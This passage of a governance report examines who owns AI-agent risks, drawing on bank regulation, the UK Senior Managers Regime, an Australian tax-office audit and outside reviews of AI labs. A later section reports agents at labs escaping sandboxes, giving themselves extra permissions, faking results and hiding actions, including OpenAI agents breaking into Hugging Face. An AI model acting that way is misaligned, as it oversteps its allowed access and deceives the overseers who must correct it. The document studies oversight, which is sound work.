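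IMDA advises companies to decide in advance what should trigger a new review, including a new model, a modified tool, strange behaviour or a change in the business. Such a trigger might have worked in March, when the retailer announced its new policy, if the agent was already in use, but it would not have worked at the end of May, when the old policy expired. An approval therefore also needs an expiry date, as does any document an agent acts on.

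### The three lines model and the rules for banks

Many large companies, and banks in particular, organize risk management in three lines. The business units that take a risk are the first line and must manage it. A separate risk function, the second line, advises them and checks their decisions. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs. This structure gives directors sources of information independent of the managers selling the product.

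At the retailer, the data, platform and product teams would all belong to the first line. The second line might have one specialist each in fraud, privacy and security, and none of them would have found anything wrong, because the customers weren't committing fraud, no personal data leaked and nobody stole a credential. Internal audit might then have confirmed that all three specialists had completed their reviews. If all three lines work from the same list of risks, they can all miss a risk that isn't on it.

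American bank regulators have published useful advice on this problem. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, covers the statistical models that banks use for decisions such as lending. It advises banks to keep an inventory of models and specify which individuals are responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. It also advises them to assess risks across models as well as one at a time, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If a bank wants to use a model for a new purpose, it should recheck whether the existing controls are adequate. If the retailer had followed that last recommendation, it would have had to reconsider the refund permission before giving it to an agent.

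The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. These three qualities are a good test for any second line. A junior risk analyst at the retailer might have had the expertise and independence but lacked the standing to win an argument with the product manager.

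A footnote, however, excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as too new and fast-changing. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices. In Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says she expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the use of agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that banks will have to work out much of this themselves.

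British rules put more weight on a named person. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, makes a senior manager responsible for a bank's whole approach to model risk and for ensuring that plans to fix weaknesses have clear owners. *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, advice from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, tells banks to name one senior manager for the models they use in stress tests, which a whole team might previously have owned.

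### An owner for the whole refund

The retailer's chart needs another row for "The company pays only the refunds it owes," with someone accountable for it. Naming the product manager would change very little, because the product manager controls neither the documents nor the payment system. Suppose the retailer instead appoints its head of returns and gives that person three things.

| What the owner gets | How the owner uses it | What happens without it |
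|---|---|---|
| A budget | Pays for a refund permission that checks purchase dates | The request waits behind the payments team's other work |
| Sight of all three teams' evidence | Compares each refund with the purchase date and the policy the agent used | The owner sees only satisfied customers |
| The right to switch the agent off | Revokes its credential at once, or has a deputy do it | Someone has to find an executive during a long weekend |

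The second of these would have made the biggest difference in October. If the 4,000 refunds were spread evenly over 72 hours, the agent was making about 56 an hour. An alert set to go off after 20 late refunds would have reached the owner's deputy in about 22 minutes. Even if the deputy took two hours to respond, the agent would have paid only about 130 late refunds, costing just under $20,000. The payment system alone could not have produced this alert because it didn't check purchase dates, so someone would have had to pay to add that check.

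The budget matters more in the long run because it lets the owner fix faults. An owner who can only switch the agent off has to choose between tolerating a fault and shutting down a service that customers like, and will probably tolerate a lot.

It also helps to make the head of returns accountable for refunds as a whole, not only for one agent. IMDA describes a company in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints, while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Even if each agent had a diligent owner, customers would still get contradictory answers. Someone who owns the outcome has to settle the conflict, and that person remains the owner when a new agent replaces an old one.

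This arrangement also has weaknesses. The head of returns needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and can't give proper attention to forty such outcomes. The three teams have to supply honest evidence, and may be slow to do so if the owner uses every mistake against them.

### When another company does part of the work

A retailer might buy its refund agent from a supplier, or let a general-purpose agent call on specialist services from several companies. Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish two boundaries that managers easily confuse. The interface boundary is where users start tasks and software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where someone reviews the result, keeps the evidence, approves the result and defends it later. AI agents make it easy to move the interface boundary to another company, but the accountability boundary may have to stay where it is.

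In their theory, the right arrangement depends on how much effort it takes to check an output and how easily responsibility for it can pass to someone else. If checking takes little effort and responsibility transfers easily, a company can buy the service as a component. If checking takes a lot of effort or responsibility can't be transferred, the company should keep control of the evidence, review and approval. The company can divide a job that contains both kinds of work.

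For the retailer, reading an order number from a photographed receipt belongs in the first group because it can immediately check its own records to see whether the number exists. Deciding whether it owes a refund is different because customers would still complain to the retailer about mistakes, even if a contract made the supplier reimburse it for them. The retailer could therefore buy the receipt reader but keep the refund decision in-house, with its head of returns still accountable for it.

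Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with cases from law, auditing, medicine and other fields but do not test it. The theory is most useful as a warning about contracts, since a company can hand over a task completely and still have to explain what went wrong.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried naming individual owners on a much larger scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by saying that they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. Thompson criticized officials for much the same excuses. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

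The PRA (2026) explains how it expects firms to meet the regime's main requirements. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that lists what they are responsible for. A Management Responsibilities Map shows how these statements fit together across the firm, so that a supervisor can look for gaps. Under the Duty of Responsibility, a regulator can punish a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove this, so a manager is not guilty just because they hold the post.

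The case closest to an AI failure came from TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. Another company in the same banking group ran the system. Many customers lost access to their accounts, and regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this outsourcing properly. The case shows that a regulator can hold one named person to account for a failure that involves both a company and its supplier. Regulators fined nobody else at TSB individually, although a project of that size involved many other senior people.

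The regime's effect on behaviour is harder to measure. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, a large majority of the firms surveyed said it had improved how people behaved. But the firms were judging rules that the PRA enforces, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it. The threat of punishment may be deterring misconduct, or managers may have learned that punishment is unlikely. The rules also have to provide for owners who leave. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) concerns changes that include more flexibility over temporary cover for vacant posts, and further reforms are planned.

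Regulators are now applying the regime to agents. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. It is less clear how much a manager must do to meet them. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that the FCA's October examples of good and bad practice do little to clarify what it expects.

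### A single owner or a scapegoat

A company that names one owner can get an answer when an agent fails. The retailer's executive could ask the head of returns why the agent paid 4,000 refunds without being told that another team was dealing with it. Knowing this, the head of returns also has a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch, such as what happens when a policy expires. If there were three equal owners, each might leave the question to the other two.

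A company can appoint an owner for free, but budgets, monitoring and engineers cost money, so it may be tempted to stop at the appointment. Ryan and colleagues call an operator who takes the blame for an AI system's outputs a "liability sink", much like Elish's "moral crumple zone". A named owner can end up in the same position. Colleagues may also become less careful once they know that someone else will have to explain any failure.

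PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* accepts that a senior manager can't inspect every decision an agent makes. It treats this as a problem for whoever designs the controls, and recommends that an executive own the company's standards for testing, monitoring and auditing agents. It says this executive's mandate matters more than their job title. This approach seems right, and it makes the owner's job more reasonable. For example, the head of returns should have to explain why nobody would have noticed 4,000 late refunds, without having to answer for each individual return.

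Such an owner could still lack the power to change anything. By Thompson's standard, how much blame people deserve depends on what else they could have done. A company can therefore test an appointment by asking what the owner could have done the day before a failure. The retailer's product manager could have written a better instruction but could not have corrected the documents or narrowed the permission. The head of returns, with a budget, the evidence and an off switch, could have prevented nearly all the loss and so would have far less excuse.

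Assigning an owner is most likely to go wrong over the budget, because someone more senior usually controls it. If the head of returns asks for $80,000 to add a purchase-date check and the executive refuses, the retailer should record the refusal and make the executive the owner of the remaining risk.

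## What audits and surveys find about ownership

When a company claims to have an owner for every AI risk, it may mean only that a register lists a name for each one. It may also mean that staff know whom to call with a concern, or that the owner has the evidence, money and authority to reduce the risk. People often treat these as the same, but a company can easily name an owner who lacks the authority, as the retailer would if it simply appointed its product manager.

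Auditors are well placed to tell them apart because they can read minutes, emails and risk registers instead of relying on managers' accounts. Most public audits concern public bodies. Government auditors report to parliaments and usually publish their work, whereas a company's internal auditors report to its board, and firms rarely publish the findings. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from organizations such as tax offices, which may be better or worse run than a typical company.

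### The Australian tax office

In early 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit of how the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) governs AI. The auditors examined governance from July 2022 to June 2024 and looked closely at 14 recently deployed models and others that help assess claims for work expenses. They read records and emails, met staff and walked through the systems.

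In May 2024 the ATO was using 43 AI models it had built itself, mainly to judge whether taxpayers' claims might break the rules. None were agents, and none made fully automated decisions, though 13 could do smaller tasks automatically, such as sending a taxpayer a message or selecting a case for a compliance check.

The auditors judged the ATO's arrangements "partly effective". Staff roles were largely defined during the design of the 14 recent models. The gaps were mostly higher up, where it wasn't always clear who was accountable for the ATO's overall approach to AI or for its models and systems. One committee existed partly to "fulfil" the automation and AI strategy, yet the ATO told the auditors that the committee had no formal role in the strategy.

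The ATO also had no complete list of its AI. In September 2024 it told the auditors that they knew about every use. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. It had since retired the original models. In January 2025 it told the auditors that commercial software containing AI was also missing from the list. These omissions came to light while the auditors and the committee were asking questions, and a private company might never have faced either.

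### A named owner above the agreed limits

The ATO's risk owner was the deputy commissioner in charge of its data division, who was "personally accountable" for the risk of getting too little value from data and analytics and the risk of misusing them. Each risk also had a manager, and each safeguard had its own owner. The auditors found that the ATO had assigned these roles as its rules required, but that the arrangement worked much less well than it looked.

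| What the owner needed | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Regular information | No structured, regular reports, though from June 2024 the risk manager generally met the owner every two weeks |
| Timely reviews | The ATO reviewed the misuse risk in December 2024, ten months late |
| Safeguards that work | Only one of the 17 safeguards against misuse dealt directly with AI, and the ATO had too little evidence to rate it |
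| A risk within agreed limits | Both risks were above their limits, and the ATO expected to bring them within limits by the end of a strategy planned for 2029 |
| Cooperation from other agencies | No arrangements for managing risks shared with agencies that use the ATO's data |

The same deputy commissioner also owned the ATO's data ethics framework and the plan for reducing both risks. In November 2024 the ATO made this person its accountable official under the government's AI policy. Giving one person all these duties makes it obvious whom to ask, but it also makes that person responsible for both getting more out of the ATO's data and preventing its misuse. This is a milder version of the conflict Thompson saw in the agency that both promoted and regulated offshore drilling.

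In November 2021 the ATO set up a panel to which staff could escalate ethical concerns. By April 2024 the panel had never met. Few concerns were likely to reach it, because 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment, though there may also have been nothing to discuss.

The 74% slightly overstates how often the ATO broke its own rules. The ATO required assessments only for models that were new or had changed significantly since January 2022. By its own count, 24 models met those criteria, and 14 of them (58%) had no assessment. The auditors thought the ATO was interpreting "significantly changed" too narrowly, so the true rate is probably somewhat different, though still high.

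The ATO accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to define who is accountable for each model and system. In its published reply, the ATO welcomed the audit and recognized the importance of accountability (ATO, 2025). It had also created a committee for data and analytics in September 2024, partly because it feared its approach would otherwise stay fragmented. However, accepting the recommendations does not guarantee that the ATO will carry them out. Creating a committee does not give the risk owner more staff, and the ATO had already told the auditors that limited resources and other priorities were slowing its work on governance.

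The audit has limits as evidence. The auditors did not show that unclear ownership had harmed any taxpayer. They mostly examined governance, and the auditor-general wrote that the office was still developing the ability to test AI tools in more technical depth.

Auditors elsewhere have found similar problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in total. It found that 15 of the 20 lists were incomplete or inaccurate. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms in 2022, and only three met all of its basic requirements. Neither result measures ownership directly, but an agency with an inaccurate list of its AI systems is unlikely to have an accurate record of who owns them.

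### Forty-four incidents at AI labs

AI labs have also allowed outside reviews, usually of their models rather than their management. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it describes as the first industry-wide assessment of misalignment risks from the agents that labs use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their sandboxes or gave themselves extra permissions, and others faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

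The count of 44 incidents depends on how hard each company looked and how much it shared, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. A lab with good monitoring could easily contribute more incidents than a careless one. The list of what agents did also doesn't show who was responsible for stopping them.

The date of METR's report may matter more for accountability than the number. The report appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents built their first message board, and two months before they broke into Hugging Face. All four companies had contributed to it, and it described agents escaping from sandboxes. By Thompson's standard, a manager at any of the companies would have had trouble arguing in July that nobody could have expected such behavior.

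The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares AI companies' safety practices. It credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal use, but concludes that it is still unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The institute recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

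That criticism fits DeepMind's three councils, whose division of powers is vague. However, the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and DeepMind may have clearer rules that it has not published.

### Six days at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face gave outsiders an unusual chance to look inside a lab after a serious failure. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate seven questions:

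- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of the seven covers who at OpenAI received a warning, who approved the restart or who owned the risk. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

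OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as July 7 to 13, but Wijk and colleagues say the official period began on June 26 and they mostly studied July 7 to 13. The longer period includes the June 27 decision to let the test continue and the July 7 restart, but leaves out late May, when an internal team first saw the message board. The choice of dates probably mattered less than the choice of questions, since the investigators had no remit to judge staff decisions on any date.

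They were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that these were incomplete, and on a third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it was free to refuse, which would have left them with only about a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually reviewed.

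METR has described what a full investigation would require, and *The Decoder* reports that one could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days and considerably less access.

| What METR wants in a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
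| Complete transcripts, or the original test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | No remit to study how the behaviour arose in training |
| A judgment on whether the planned repairs would work | No remit |

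OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' published report except a general description of its scope and terms. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the published report notes it.

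### How independent was it?

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts because there were too many for three people. They describe their AI assistants as often unreliable, report that some of the assistants' errors went unnoticed for a while, and expect that others remain.

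METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes their account more believable. It also shows that a company can influence an investigation without redacting anything.

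In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter objected that OpenAI was taking full credit for an independent investigation while limiting what it could cover. They wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested that lawmakers consider requiring both after severe incidents if companies won't volunteer them.

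The investigators present the arrangement more favourably. They call it an excellent precedent, praise the researchers who answered their questions, and think it was valuable to bring in outsiders while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. METR also thinks quick, narrow investigations can be useful for establishing basic facts while a longer one continues.

Both views are reasonable because they concern different purposes of the investigation. It revealed a lot about how agents behave, and its findings about the agents' motives contradicted OpenAI's first account. But it could do very little to hold OpenAI accountable, because the investigators could not judge the company's decisions or impose consequences. Even the commenter's proposal would provide only part of what was missing, since the transportation board can demand evidence and publish its judgment but leaves penalties to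 others.

### Better terms at Anthropic

The terms of a review can vary a lot, even between the same two organizations. In 2026, three of METR's arrangements with Anthropic gave the company very different powers.

| Review | What METR could examine | What the company could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach, July–August | Transcripts, message-board data and conversations with researchers | Remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
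| Part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Block publication or remove any part |
| Anthropic's models and safety practices, from October | Internal tools and staff, much as an employee could | Remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance |

Anthropic had powers over the review of its risk report but did not use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. They describe the review as fairly lightweight. The review appeared on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the more generous terms, because METR had agreed to do it earlier.

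In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises a METR team "employee-like access" under a new arrangement, and METR will publish its results. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can remove details such as customer data or model designs, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, which makes an unreasonable removal embarrassing.

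Researchers with this kind of access could find out who owns a risk at Anthropic, ask other staff whether they know who the owner is, and read the owner's requests to see what happened next. They could not have done this with only a risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. A company is most likely to regret a voluntary arrangement when the outsiders find something serious.

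### Why surveys of ownership disagree

Audits examine a few organizations in depth, while surveys cover many more. Survey results can seem contradictory. One survey may find that most organizations have AI governance in place, and another that most people don't know who is responsible for what.

An organization can truthfully report having an AI policy while its staff are confused about their responsibilities. In 2023–24, 56 Australian government bodies told ANAO that they had adopted AI, up from 27 the year before. Of the 56, 36 bodies (64%) had internal policies on its use, but only 15 (27%) had policies for checking that use. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, most of the product staff said that they or their teams were unclear about responsibility. The Australian figures come from organizations reporting which documents they have, whereas Smith and colleagues asked individuals whether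 they understood their duties.

Whether a survey counts companies or agents can make an even bigger difference. For example, nine companies might each have 10 agents, all with owners, while a tenth has 910 agents, none with an owner. A survey of these companies would find that 90% have an owner for every agent, but a survey of their agents would find that only 9% have an owner.

Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may know that the company appointed an owner last year but not that the owner has since left. An engineer may never have heard of an owner who is doing the job well. A larger sample reduces only random error. Chance can easily shift a result near 50% by about 7 percentage points in a random sample of 200 people and by about 2 in a sample of 2,000, but 2,000 executives can still all be wrong about the same thing. People who agree to answer a survey on AI governance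 are also rarely a random sample.

Many of these surveys come from companies that sell a related product, such as software for tracking agents, and benefit if readers learn that most agents have no owner. This doesn't make the results false, and a vendor may know the problem better than anyone. But the sponsor usually chooses the questions, and their wording affects the answers. Almost any company can say that somebody is in charge of AI, but few careful people would say they are "fully confident" that they can account for every agent.

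A company can run its own checks. For example, one with 100 agents might get these invented results.

| Claim | How to check it | Agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| An owner exists | See whether the register names a current employee | 95 |
| Staff know the owner | Ask one person from each team separately, without letting them look it up | 60 |
| The owner can act | Ask the owner or a deputy to switch off a test copy on a Sunday, and check what happened to their past requests for money or changes | 25 |

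A survey might report any of these three numbers as the share of agents with an owner. The first check is by far the quickest, since one person with the register could finish it in an afternoon. It is probably the one most companies have in mind when they say their agents have owners.

The ATO would have passed the first check for its two data risks. ANAO did not report testing whether ordinary staff could name the owner. The late review, the missing reports and the years in which the risks exceeded the agreed limits all suggest that the owner had a clear duty but too little help to act on it.
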